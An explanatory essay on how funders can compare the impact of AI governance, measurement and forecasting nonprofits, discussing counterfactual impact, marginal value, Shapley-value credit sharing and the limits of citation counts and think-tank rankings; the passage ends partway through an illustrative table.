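# How funders can compare the impact of AI governance and forecasting research organisations

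## What do these organisations do, and why do funders want to compare them?

AI governance research studies how governments, companies and other institutions should handle artificial intelligence, including which risks deserve rules and what those rules could realistically require. In two smaller, related fields, measurement groups track the chips, data centres and test scores that show how fast AI is advancing, and forecasters estimate the probability of future AI developments and later check their estimates against events. Most organisations in these fields are nonprofits that depend on grants and give most of their work away. They have few sales to compare, so a philanthropic funder choosing between two of them needs another way to tell which does more good.

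### Four kinds of organisation

Policy research groups write reports for people who make rules, and spend a good deal of time explaining them in person. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), based in London, ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff. GovAI (2026) reported expenses of $11.9 million for the year, almost double those of 2024. Officials in Britain, the European Union and the United States use its work, as do AI companies writing their safety frameworks, which set out the level of risk a company will not accept from its own systems. GovAI also trained 81 fellows on three-month placements in 2025, and about 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Because its budget pays for training as well as reports, dividing it by the number of papers would make GovAI look less cost-effective than it is.

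The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) does much of its work in Washington. In its review of the year, IAPS (2025) counted eight major reports, more than 40 media features and ten new staff, but gave no budget, so a reader cannot work out what any of this cost. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), part of Georgetown University, covers a wider range of technologies. *Tracking AI Chips*, which CSET published in September 2026 and which is typical of its output, assesses whether regulators could verify where advanced chips are and whether doing so would be worth the cost.

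Epoch AI is the leading example of a measurement group. It keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres (using satellite images and building permits for the last of these) and publishes an index that combines many test scores into one measure of a model's ability. It had 21 full-time staff in 2025 and spent $5 million, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch makes no policy recommendations, on principle, so it affects policy largely through other people's work. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, told Epoch that it is among the organisations Anderljung cites most. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, the large US funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, said that the funder often uses numbers from Epoch's reports in its own analysis of when powerful AI will arrive. Epoch chose these testimonials for a document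 that also asks for donations and includes no unhappy users. The testimonials also show how closely organisations in the field are connected, since GovAI is a think tank that competes with Epoch for grants and Coefficient Giving is Epoch's main donor.

Forecasting research groups ask a chosen panel, usually a mix of subject experts and people with good forecasting records, to give numerical answers to questions that matter to a decision. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded, specialises in conditional questions, such as how much a particular safeguard would reduce a particular risk. Its work reaches officials, AI companies and funders. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists two grants from February 2025 totalling $10.08 million over three years, or about $3.4 million a year.

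Forecasting platforms instead supply a crowd of forecasters and the software to combine their predictions. Metaculus runs a website where anyone can enter a probability on a public question, and it combines the entries into a running forecast that anyone can see. Its users range from hobbyists to researchers who want a quick estimate. In April 2024 it received $2.75 million to develop the site, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*.

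The work of these kinds of organisation sometimes overlaps. In 2025 researchers from FRI and GovAI published a joint study of AI and biological risk, in which experts and forecasters estimated how growing AI capabilities would affect the chance of an epidemic. The study found that AI models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected until after 2030. GovAI lists the study among its own publications, so a funder who added up each group's achievements from its own list could easily count it twice. Avoiding this raises the problem of attribution, which is how to assign a share of a result to one of several parties who helped cause it.

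### One chain from paper to outcome

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which an organisation expects its work to lead to a better outcome. Location checks on AI chips are a useful example because the chain is fairly short and much of it is public.

The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get round the restrictions. One proposed remedy is to verify where each chip is after its sale. IAPS published a paper on this, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks.

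The evidence for a link between them is weaker. IAPS says that the act incorporated its research, and that the White House's AI Action Plan reflects its recommendations on location verification. This is IAPS's own account, in a letter that ends with a request for donations. It may well be accurate, but an outsider would see the same order of events and the same similarity if congressional staff had picked up the idea from somebody else.

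More people get involved as a bill moves towards becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and in mid-November negotiators were still discussing whether to add it to the annual defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) expected the defence bill's final text in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association had opposed the act in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that representatives of Nvidia, a member of that association, privately said the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. If that private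 assurance helped keep supporters behind the bill, it did more for the bill than most reports could. CSET's study appeared in September, too late to influence the original draft but early enough to affect the final one.

Even if the bill became law, it would leave the choice of security method open. The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience but quotes the bill directly, points out that Commerce would choose from several options, and that either on-site audits or location signals from the chip would meet the requirement. If Commerce chose audits, years of technical research into location signals might have little influence on the rule.

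After that, the rule has to work. Rehman observes that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, and a smuggler with notice can move the chips before the inspector arrives. Nobody can have data yet on whether the rule works. Fewer smuggled chips would also be only a means to something else, perhaps a lower chance of a catastrophe involving AI, and there is almost no evidence about effects that distant. Environmental funders can at least measure carbon dioxide. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that the events AI funders want to prevent are rare or have never happened, so these funders get almost no feedback and rely on indirect signs.

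*Uptake* is documented use of research by someone outside the organisation that produced it. A bill that drew on the IAPS paper would be an example. Uptake is usually the last step in this chain that a researcher can document. A *diffuse outcome* is a result spread over so many people and decisions that no single event shows all of it. A fall in smuggling would be one, because it would depend on legislators, Commerce officials, chipmakers and inspectors, and would consist of thousands of illegal sales that never took place.

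*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation or the grant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the act had a 40% chance of becoming law without the IAPS paper and a 45% chance with it. The paper's impact on passage is then five percentage points, however often the drafters quoted it. If the law would lead to an effective rule half the time, and that rule would cut smuggling by 30%, the paper's expected effect is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.3, or a 0.75% cut in smuggling. None of these inputs is easy to estimate, and an error in any of them makes the result wrong too.

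The "or the grant" in that definition matters too, because if one donor had turned IAPS down, another might have paid for the same paper. Campos and Schiff describe a long dispute of this kind over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the money helped OpenAI speed up AI development and so raised the risks. Defenders answer that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere or a little earlier, while the grant may have bought some say over safety. Both sides agree on what was paid and to whom, but they disagree about what would have happened without the grant, and so about whether it did good or harm.

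### Who pays

Coefficient is by far the largest funder. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation, although other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025. According to Campos and Schiff, its support for work on the extreme risks of AI goes back about a decade and had reached $330 million by 2023. Rough estimates from public information put its AI safety grants for 2025 alone at about $400 million, including technical research as well as governance. On the same rough basis, Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, directed about $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn finances, directed about $35 million.

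Individual organisations can be even more dependent. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more received since 2022. Coefficient, under its old and new names, gave about $47.8 million of the roughly $50 million with stated amounts, or about 96%. Coefficient's latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, is more than four times what Epoch spent in all of 2025. Epoch also earns fees from clients, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but the list does not give those amounts. GovAI's dependence is harder to measure because it names its main donors without amounts. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* shows a $2.8 million grant, equal to nearly a quarter of GovAI's expenses that year. It followed another grant the month before.

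Because funding is so concentrated, fundraising success is a poor guide to quality. A group that has raised a lot of money may have persuaded one grantmaking team several times rather than many independent donors.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Funding is growing quickly. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, from malaria to farm animals, up by more than half from the year before. Its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) also predicts a surge of new philanthropy from the AI boom.

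Much of that surge would come from people who work at AI companies and own part of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to go public on October 26, 2026 and amended its filing in November. Its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Employees with shares may become donors as well. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach governance or forecasting research, and the amount available depends on the market value of the equity. But many of these donors won't have a grantmaking staff or a decade of private conversations to draw on. Projects such as grantmaking.ai, a public database of funding opportunities with reviewers' opinions, are meant to help them.

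There is a respectable case for spending less effort on comparison. Coefficient has traditionally tried to equalise marginal returns, shifting money until an extra dollar does about as much good in one place as in another. This requires estimating each group's marginal value, meaning the good done by the next dollar rather than the average over all dollars. But in the same letter, chief executive Alexander Berger argues that many of the funder's best grants went to organisations its own staff helped start, and that staff should give this work more attention as budgets grow. Early promise can also be hard to see. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, now a large training programme for AI safety researchers, and no ranking by track record would have put it near the top. Scoring existing groups also leaves staff less time to help start new ones.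 This is a serious objection for Coefficient, but it matters less for a new donor with a few million dollars and no staff, who will mostly be choosing among existing groups.

Forecasting organisations face the hardest questions from funders. Coefficient Giving has closed its Forecasting Fund, which it says aimed to make explicit, checkable predictions more common. Forecasting proposals now presumably compete for money with everything else a programme could support.

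In 2026 critics asked what years of forecasting grants had achieved, and said that the field should prove its worth or lose its funding. Its defenders reply that the benefits are diffuse and often confidential, and that forecasting should be compared with think tanks such as GovAI and data providers such as Epoch, whose benefits are just as hard to measure. That comparison helps funders only if they can evaluate think tanks and data providers, and there is no accepted method for doing so. Funders therefore need to know whether they can compare such different organisations fairly, what they should measure, and how much money they should move based on the results.

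## What quantity should a comparison estimate?

An evaluator could estimate an organisation's total past impact, the value of one past grant to it, or the expected value of the next dollar it receives. People often quote one of these as if it were another, though they can differ greatly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a think tank has spent $10 million over five years and done good worth 1,000 points, or 100 points per million dollars. One funder gave $2 million of that. If that funder had refused, the think tank would have raised $1.5 million from other donors and dropped one project worth 60 points. The grant was therefore worth 60 points, plus whatever good those donors did with the $1.5 million they did not give to the think tank. If the think tank now struggles to hire, its next million might add only 20 points. A group that has averaged half as many points per million dollars,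 but has two good researchers it could hire with more funding, could easily add more than that with its next million.

A funder deciding where to give needs to estimate the expected value of the next dollar to each group. Past impact is useful evidence, since groups that have done good work tend to keep doing it. But the funder also has to know what each group would do with more money, and what other donors are about to do.

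### Why the best group may not be the best use of the next dollar

In global health, for example, the charity evaluator GiveWell made the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, its top recommendation in late 2011 and tracked $10.6 million in donations that followed. The foundation's largest distribution until then was 270,000 nets. It now had money for about 4 million, which meant negotiating with national governments, and two years later it still had no agreement large enough to use most of the money. GiveWell stopped recommending further donations, while still calling the foundation outstanding (*Change in Against Malaria Foundation recommendation status (room-for-more-funding-related)*).

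The foundation disagreed, saying that it could distribute all the nets it could buy if it accepted high rates of theft, but that it preferred to wait for partners who would guard against that. Giving What We Can talked to both sides and kept the charity on its own list (*Why we continue to recommend the Against Malaria Foundation*, 2013). GiveWell also thought that a much larger sum, around $30–40 million, might have helped, because the foundation could then have supplied a whole country by itself. Marginal value can therefore fall and then rise again as funding grows. The same may be true for a policy group if only a large grant would let it open an office in a second capital.

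Some reviewers of AI groups already separate quality from need. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who has helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, rates each group separately on confidence and on how much money it needs. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (2025), he gives the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI, his top confidence rating but lists it as needing no funding for now. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* reports a similar judgement about Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Large grants from Open Philanthropy made it probably the safest choice but also left it less short of money than its rivals.

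A group with an unfilled funding gap is not necessarily weak. In a discussion under Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a commenter who has sometimes picked grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund named five groups that could put another $10 million to good use, and asked why Coefficient had not funded them. Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly might still lack money. The group may want a wider range of donors, its extra work may do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar for the next dollar, the gap may have opened only recently, or the group may be waiting for a staff member to look at it. The last two reasons are unrelated to the value of the work, so a donor who finds such a group early may get unusually good value for money.

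The value of a dollar also depends on who gives it. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient wants to attract those donors and showed no calculation, but its reasons are plausible. For example, a European policy group gains credibility from European money, and many groups don't want one funder to supply most of their budget. Suppose a group will take at most half its income from Good Ventures. Each outside dollar then lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. If Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that dollar on something half as good, the outside donor has added as much good as 1 + 1 − 0.5, or 1.5, dollars given to the group. But if Good Ventures would have filled the gap anyway, the outside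 gift only frees Good Ventures' money, and the donor has in effect paid for whatever Good Ventures funds next.

An estimate of marginal value made this winter could be badly out of date by summer, in either direction, because other donors' plans can change quickly. In 2026 Coefficient gave GiveWell $1 billion and, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion*, conceded that further money directed by GiveWell would do less good per dollar than in the previous couple of years. AI groups may soon see a similar change. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and at the offering price its founders' pledges came to $112 billion. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring. Canelakes (2026) points out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders'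 pledges are also voluntary and revocable.

Mowshowitz objects to considering only the marginal effect of a donation. If donors pay only for work that would otherwise stop, a group gains by putting its best project at risk, and a group that protects its core work from the fundraising cycle loses out. Mowshowitz wants donors to reward exceptional past work as well, by giving more than the next project seems to justify. Mowshowitz's income comes partly from unconditional gifts of this kind, but the point about incentives holds regardless. Rewards for past work are a reason to estimate past impact carefully. They are also a separate line in a funder's budget, and mixing them into estimates of the next dollar's impact produces a number that measures neither past impact nor the effect of further funding.

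### Dividing the credit for a joint result

Past impact is hard to estimate when several groups worked on the same thing. Suppose two groups campaigned for a protective clause in a law, and the clause is worth 100 points. Either group might have been able to win the clause alone, or winning it might have taken both.

| | Either group was enough | Both groups were needed |
|---|---|---|
| Value with group A only | 100 | 0 |
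| Value with group B only | 100 | 0 |
| Value with both | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual impact of each | 0 | 100 |
| Sum of the two counterfactual impacts | 0 | 200 |
| Shapley value of each | 50 | 50 |

Each counterfactual figure is a correct answer to the question "what would have happened without this group?", but the figures don't sum to the clause's value. A funder who added up the credit in both groups' impact reports might find 200 points for a clause worth 100, or none for a clause that exists.

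The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result by averaging each party's added value over every order in which the parties could join. For party *i* among *n* parties it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of parties that leaves out *i*, |S| is the number of parties in the set, and v(S) is what they would achieve without anyone else. The last bracket is the value that *i* adds on joining them. The fraction in front is the share of all joining orders in which exactly those parties come before *i*.

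Two groups can be ordered in only two ways. If either group alone was enough, A adds 100 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both were needed, A adds 0 when it comes first and 100 when it comes second. A's average is 50 in both cases.

The forecaster and researcher Nuño Sempere argued for using this rule in philanthropy in *Shapley values* (2019). It is the only rule that meets all four of these conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable parties get equal shares, a party that never adds anything gets nothing, and shares from separate projects can be summed. Counterfactual impact fails the first condition. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero, and their impacts add up to zero rather than to the value of calculus.

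Sempere also argues that counterfactual thinking leads donors to choose badly. In one example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A large project costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good, while two small projects cost $1,000 and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund the large project, each can claim all 15 units, for a total of 30, because the project would have failed without either donor's money. If they fund the small projects, each can claim only 10. Donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact will therefore choose the large project, producing 15 units instead of 20. Under the Shapley rule, each would get credit for 7.5 units from the large project or 10 from a small one, so they would choose the small projects.

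The reply is that funders need the counterfactual to make a decision. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the large project and cannot get it back. Alice can now complete it and produce 15 units, or fund a small project and produce 10. If she compares her Shapley shares as before, 7.5 against 10, she picks the small project and the world loses 5 units. She can correct this by treating Bob's money as fixed, since he no longer has a choice to make, and her share of the large project is then 15. But with only one party left, the Shapley value is the same as the counterfactual, as Sempere notes. If neither has paid yet, Alice and Bob can talk, see that two small projects would produce 20 units and the large one only 15, and fund the small projects without dividing any credit.

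The argument for Shapley values is stronger when the same donors interact year after year. If Alice always completes the funding for projects Bob has started, Bob learns to commit early to his favourites and leave the remaining cost to her. A funder in Alice's position should think about how its habits change what other donors do. But that still means asking what would happen otherwise, for a policy instead of a single gift.

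The table shows the same problem. Both groups have a Shapley value of 50 in both versions, but a funder can safely drop one of them only in the version where either alone was enough. Counterfactual figures can also mislead, since a funder who saw two zeros and cut both groups would lose the clause. A funder can avoid both mistakes by estimating what each possible set of grants would achieve, rather than scoring each group separately and adding up the scores. Real cases usually fall between the two extremes. If each group alone had an independent 60% chance of winning the clause, the two together would have an 84% chance. Each group's counterfactual impact would then be 24 percentage points and its Shapley value 42. The second group is partly a backup, but the 24 points it adds can be well worth the grant.

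Shapley values also depend on how an evaluator counts the parties. In Sempere's invented example, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring another 500,000 people to a government vaccination programme. If the evaluator counts the government as one party, the charity's share is 250,000 people, at $0.40 each. Counting the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, reduces that share to about 45,000 people, at $2.20 each, though the charity has done the same work. An evaluator dividing credit for the Chip Security Act would have to decide whether to count Congress as a single party or count its several hundred members separately.

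Calculating Shapley values is also laborious, because it needs an estimate for every possible combination of parties. Sempere later asked for counterfactual value in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), because estimating the Shapley value "is a headache". Shapley values are still a sensible way to share out a prize, or to add up the records of several groups without counting a joint study twice, but a funder should use counterfactuals to choose the next grant.

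### Time horizon and harm

A comparison also needs an end date. Suppose a research group produces 10 points a year for three years and then nothing, while a training programme produces nothing for three years and then 10 points a year for seven. The research group leads 30 to 0 after three years, but the training programme leads 70 to 30 after ten. If the important decisions about AI might all be made within three years, the funder should multiply the programme's 70 points by the chance that they won't be. The two are equal when the chance that they won't be is about 43%.

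Funders disagree about this. Muehlhauser writes that Coefficient has put more effort into starting new organisations as its staff have come to expect powerful AI sooner. A funder who expects slower progress would value GovAI's fellowships more highly than one who expects the decisive period to end before most fellows reach senior jobs. They could not resolve this difference in expectations by studying GovAI.

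A comparison should also count harm, because policy work can backfire, for instance by provoking opposition to a whole class of rules. An aggressive campaign with a 60% chance of doing 100 points of good and a 40% chance of doing 80 points of harm would have an expected value of 28 points. An evaluator who counted only successes would score it at 60, ahead of a cautious group certain to do 40 points of good. Scales that run from zero to ten and lists of achievements both build in this mistake.

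Harm is no easier to attribute than good. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early language model. Only the first release does any damage. Each person's counterfactual harm is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway, while under the Shapley rule each gets a tenth of the blame. A tenth seems closer to the truth than zero for assigning responsibility afterwards. But a funder deciding whether to pay one of the ten not to release the model should consider that this would prevent no damage.

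### Which groups belong in the comparison

The comparison class is the set of organisations similar enough in purpose and method to be judged against each other. If the class is narrow, such as forecasting platforms only, an evaluator can use the same measures for every organisation, but can't tell whether the best platform is a worse use of money than an average think tank. A wider class allows that comparison, but the funder has to convert forecasts, reports and trained staff into one unit, and the choice of conversion can affect the result more than anything the organisations did.

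A rough model in *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), by the donor Michael Dickens, made AI policy about three times as cost-effective as technical safety research, but the ratio depended heavily on the inputs. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised it above 1,000. It fell below one, favouring technical research, if researchers had close to an even chance of making AI safe without government help. Dickens says he chose policy before building the model.

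Mowshowitz sorts groups by type and then into three levels of confidence, without ranking them exactly, but still names one top pick across all categories because a reader making a single donation has to choose. The right comparison class depends on where the money could otherwise go. A donor with a fund reserved for forecasting needs to compare only forecasting groups. Coefficient, which no longer has such a fund, needs a wider class. GovAI belongs in two classes, one for training and one for research, and an evaluator should split its costs between them before comparing either part.

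### The funder's own worldview

Two funders can agree on every fact about two groups and still rank them in opposite orders. Suppose one group audits hiring software and each year spares 20,000 job applicants an unfair rejection. Another works on controls for very powerful AI and each year lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With about 8 billion people alive, each year's work saves 8,000 lives on average. A funder who fears extinction will prefer the second group, and by far more if they also count future generations. A funder concerned mainly with discrimination may think it more urgent to help people whom AI systems already treat unfairly.

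In practice the two would probably also dispute the one-in-a-million figure, which nobody can check. Better evidence could narrow that part of the disagreement because it is about facts, but a funder can't use evidence about either group to decide how much weight to give to people not yet born.

People who fear extinction from AI also disagree about how to prevent it. Dickens lists several pairs of opposed strategies, such as cooperating with AI companies or fighting them, and introducing strict rules immediately or taking the time to write careful ones. Dickens wants to slow AI development down. Someone who thinks safety researchers need more advanced models to study would regard a successful slowdown campaign as harmful, and should score it lower the more effective it is. Mowshowitz therefore tells donors not to fund any group whose policies they think are bad, whatever Mowshowitz thinks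 of the group.

A single published ranking cannot serve all these funders. An evaluator can still help them by reporting an intermediate result that doesn't depend on their values, such as how much a group's work raised the chance that a particular clause was adopted. Each funder can then decide how much they value the clause, and some will consider it harmful.

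## What can citations, media mentions and rankings show?

Counts of the documents that mention a think tank mostly measure attention. They are useful because research usually needs some attention before it can influence anyone, but they also rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to influence. A funder with forty applications to read may want to rank them by these counts because counting one think tank's mentions takes only an afternoon. Working out how far the think tank raised the chance of a particular clause being adopted takes much longer, and people may still dispute the answer.

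### Academic citations

An academic citation shows that another researcher found a paper and thought it worth citing. Citations are useful evidence of impact for groups that hope to influence other researchers, but weaker evidence for groups that write for officials. Researchers also cite some kinds of work more than others. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than leading universities did. A nonprofit that writes about export controls would look negligible by this measure.

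Researchers don't always cite the work they learned most from. *How and Why do Researchers Reference Data?* (2023) describes a survey in which strategic reasons for citing were more common than familiarity with the work or a high opinion of it. Researchers can also stop citing the source of an idea once the idea becomes common knowledge. In *Hidden citations obscure true impact in science* (2024), Meng, Varol and Barabási searched the full text of papers for clear mentions of a discovery without a reference to the original publication. For influential discoveries, these hidden citations outnumbered the formal ones.

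Authors can inflate citation counts by citing themselves and their friends. References made up by language models are another source of error. In an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers, reported by The Decoder, the rate of made-up references had risen more than twelvefold since 2023. Loose matching software might count some of these as citations of real papers.

### How a policy-citation database works

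For groups that write for officials, citations in policy documents are more relevant. The main source is Overton, a searchable database launched in 2019. Its software downloads public documents from selected governments, international bodies, think tanks and charities. It scans each text for anything resembling a reference, extracts details such as the title and year, and searches for a match in Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. It checks Overton's own collection for references to other policy documents.

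This method misses a lot. Many AI policy reports appear only on the publishing group's website and have no Crossref entry, so Overton can match them only if it also collects that group's documents. The method can't detect a memo emailed to an official. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Overton's matching is designed to avoid recording false references, even if it misses some real ones.

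Murat and colleagues analysed all 17.5 million documents in the database as of June 2025. American sources supplied 40% of them. About 67% were in English, and these accounted for 83% of the references to research, partly because the software works best on Western reference styles. Japan supplied more documents than almost any other country, but the software found few references in them. A group that advises officials in Tokyo will therefore tend to look less influential than an equally useful one in Washington.

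Overton also counts think tank reports as policy documents. Murat and colleagues found that only 4.7% of government documents cite research, compared with 31% of think tank documents. Think tank documents make up 6% of the database but, on these figures, about a quarter of the documents that cite research (0.06 × 0.31 ÷ 0.077, where 0.077 is the share of all documents that cite research). An evaluator who wants to know what governments use should therefore exclude think tank documents.

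Counts can also rise simply because the database is growing. Szomszor and Adie (2022) had 4.5 million documents to analyse in the Overton database, about a quarter of the number available in mid-2025.

Think tanks write a small share of the policy material that governments cite. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, examined 1.2 million government documents that contained at least one reference. Governments wrote 80% of the policy material these documents cited, intergovernmental bodies wrote 11%, and think tanks and all other organisations wrote the remaining 9%.

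In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that when American government bodies cite a policy document that itself draws on science, the document most often comes from a think tank. Across about 49,000 House and Senate committee documents, committees cited left-leaning think tanks more under Democratic control and right-leaning ones more under Republican control. An American group's citation count could therefore fall after an election even if its work was as good as before.

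### How often a citation reflects real use

The most careful checks come from health research. In *Evaluating Overton and Altmetric as tools for tracking healthcare research use*, Tunn, Alderdice and colleagues (2025) looked for citations to 110 articles from a research unit that the British government funds to inform maternity and newborn care. Overton returned 188 documents, of which 115 remained after the team read them and removed duplicates, errors and irrelevant items. Fourteen of the removed documents cited an article only in a list of excluded evidence.

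A second database, Altmetric, brought the total to 134 citations, spread over 43 of the 110 articles. The other 61% had none, although the unit exists to inform policy. The median citation came about three and a half years (183 weeks) after publication. At that pace, half the citations to an AI report from early 2025 would arrive after mid-2028. Policymakers took up the unit's Covid research faster and may do the same with AI research, but a low citation count is still weak evidence against a new group.

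In *Does citation matter?*, Newson, Rychetnik and colleagues (2018) started instead from 86 documents on childhood obesity from the government of New South Wales, Australia. Only 21 were public and cited peer-reviewed research on obesity, so an automated search for such citations would have found nothing in the other three-quarters. Officials had also used research without citing it, for instance through reviews they had commissioned, and some of the research they did cite only supported points marginal to the policy. Newson and colleagues concluded that a citation shows research was accessible and relevant, but not necessarily that it affected the policy.

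A citation count may miss the most useful work. In *From evidence to impact*, Distel, Grimpe and Poetz (2026) found that diabetes treatment guidelines often formally cited research without discussing it, and often discussed research without citing it. Research that was discussed but not cited tended to have more actual impact on patients and carers, while research that was cited but not discussed was associated with scientific impact. AI policy may differ, but its officials can also learn about research in ways that leave no citation. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* notes that policymakers prefer to get scientific information from the internet, meetings and emails to colleagues.

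A group can quite easily raise its own count of policy citations. Tunn and colleagues found that some of the citing documents were written submissions to parliamentary committees. A group could therefore cite its own reports in a submission and may gain a policy citation without persuading anyone.

### Hearings, official reports, press and downloads

An invitation to testify shows that a committee knows a group and expects its evidence to be useful. Anyone can count these invitations, and the policy chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index (2026) uses data on congressional witnesses. But committees often choose witnesses who already agree with them, and the record leaves out people who brief staff in private. A group can also add to its total by testifying on bills that have no chance of passing.

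The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, seems a better place to look for citations. More than 100 experts wrote the second edition, published in February 2026. Nobody appears to have published a count of which organisations it cites most. Such a count would be easy to make but hard to interpret, because some of the writers come from the organisations a funder would be comparing. The writing group for the 2025 edition included GovAI's executive director, Ben Garfinkel (Knott, *2025 AI Safety Report*). People may cite their colleagues' work more simply because they know it best. The report also makes no policy recommendations (Inside Privacy, 2026), so Epoch's data is probably more useful to it than a proposal from IAPS.

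Press coverage shows that journalists find a group worth quoting, and it may help research reach officials. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, an analysis of nearly 150,000 articles, found that articles with more news and blog mentions had more policy citations. Academic citations were even more strongly linked to policy citations. A popular topic could raise all three, so a funder who adds them up may be counting the same popularity three times. Press counts are also easy to inflate, since thirty newspapers that reprint one wire story produce thirty mentions. Some groups avoid publicity because officials confide more in advisers who stay out of the news, and press counts miss these groups.

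Downloads are the natural count for a data provider, but they can greatly overstate or understate how many people use the data. A script that fetches a database every night produces 365 downloads a year for a single user. Conversely, thousands of people may read the AI Index's policy chapter, which draws on Epoch's data, without visiting Epoch's site.

### Alumni in relevant jobs

Groups that train people usually count how many find work in the field. GovAI lists the US Senate, the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind among the places its alumni went in 2025. Placement counts can reflect value that citations miss, because someone in a government post may influence hundreds of decisions, including some on questions that no think tank has studied yet.

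However, selective programmes choose people who had good prospects anyway. If 60 out of 100 fellows find jobs in the field, but 50 would have done so without the fellowship, the programme has added ten people. Even ten may be an overestimate, since each of them may have taken a post that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good.

A funder could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. This would still overstate the programme's effect somewhat, because the programme presumably admitted the stronger candidates. If each group had 80 people and the placement rates were 60% and 50%, the margin of error on the ten-point gap would be about 15 points either way. Distinguishing a gap that size from chance would take about 190 people in each group, which for GovAI means more than two years of fellows.

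A programme can also improve its placement rate without improving its training, by admitting people who already have job offers or by defining "AI governance" broadly. Two programmes may both count the same person as a placement. Funders disagree about which jobs should count, since some regard a post at an AI company as a success and others as a loss.

### Think tank rankings

The best-known ranking was the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann ran at the University of Pennsylvania. Each year his programme asked thousands of think tanks, journalists, donors and policymakers to nominate institutes, then asked peers and experts to rank the nominees by category. The index measured reputation among the people who replied, few of whom could have known more than a small fraction of the institutes well.

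On Think Tanks, a website about the sector, repeatedly criticised the index. It complained about a stream of emails asking for nominations and passed on a rumour, which it stressed was unconfirmed, that institutes refusing to take part might fall in the ranking. But CIPPEC, an Argentine think tank, called the index an "extremely important tool" in its tribute *A word in memory of James McGann* (2021). After McGann died in November 2021, the board of the Think Tanks and Civil Societies Program, which produced the index, promised to continue the work, but the *2020 Global Go To Think Tank Index Report*, published in January 2021, seems to have been the last edition.

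Newer rankings use citations instead of votes. Overton's *Which think tanks are cited most often by the UK Government?* ranked the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, first, with citations in 157 government documents from 2015 to 2021. Overton described a similar list as a "toy analysis" because it did not adjust for an institute's age or subject. A young AI policy group would rank low on either list, however good its work.

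Think Tank Alert ranks institutes by scholarly influence and citations from other think tanks. The ranking partly rewards having many allies, because American think tanks with a political leaning cite their own side about five times as often as the other side, as Kim and colleagues found.

### Why citations per dollar can mislead

Dividing citations by budget can make the comparison worse, even though it seems fairer to small groups. In an invented example, 400 documents cite a data provider's charts in passing, while a policy group writes one memo that an agency copies into a rule.

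| | Data provider | Policy group |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $4 million | $1 million |
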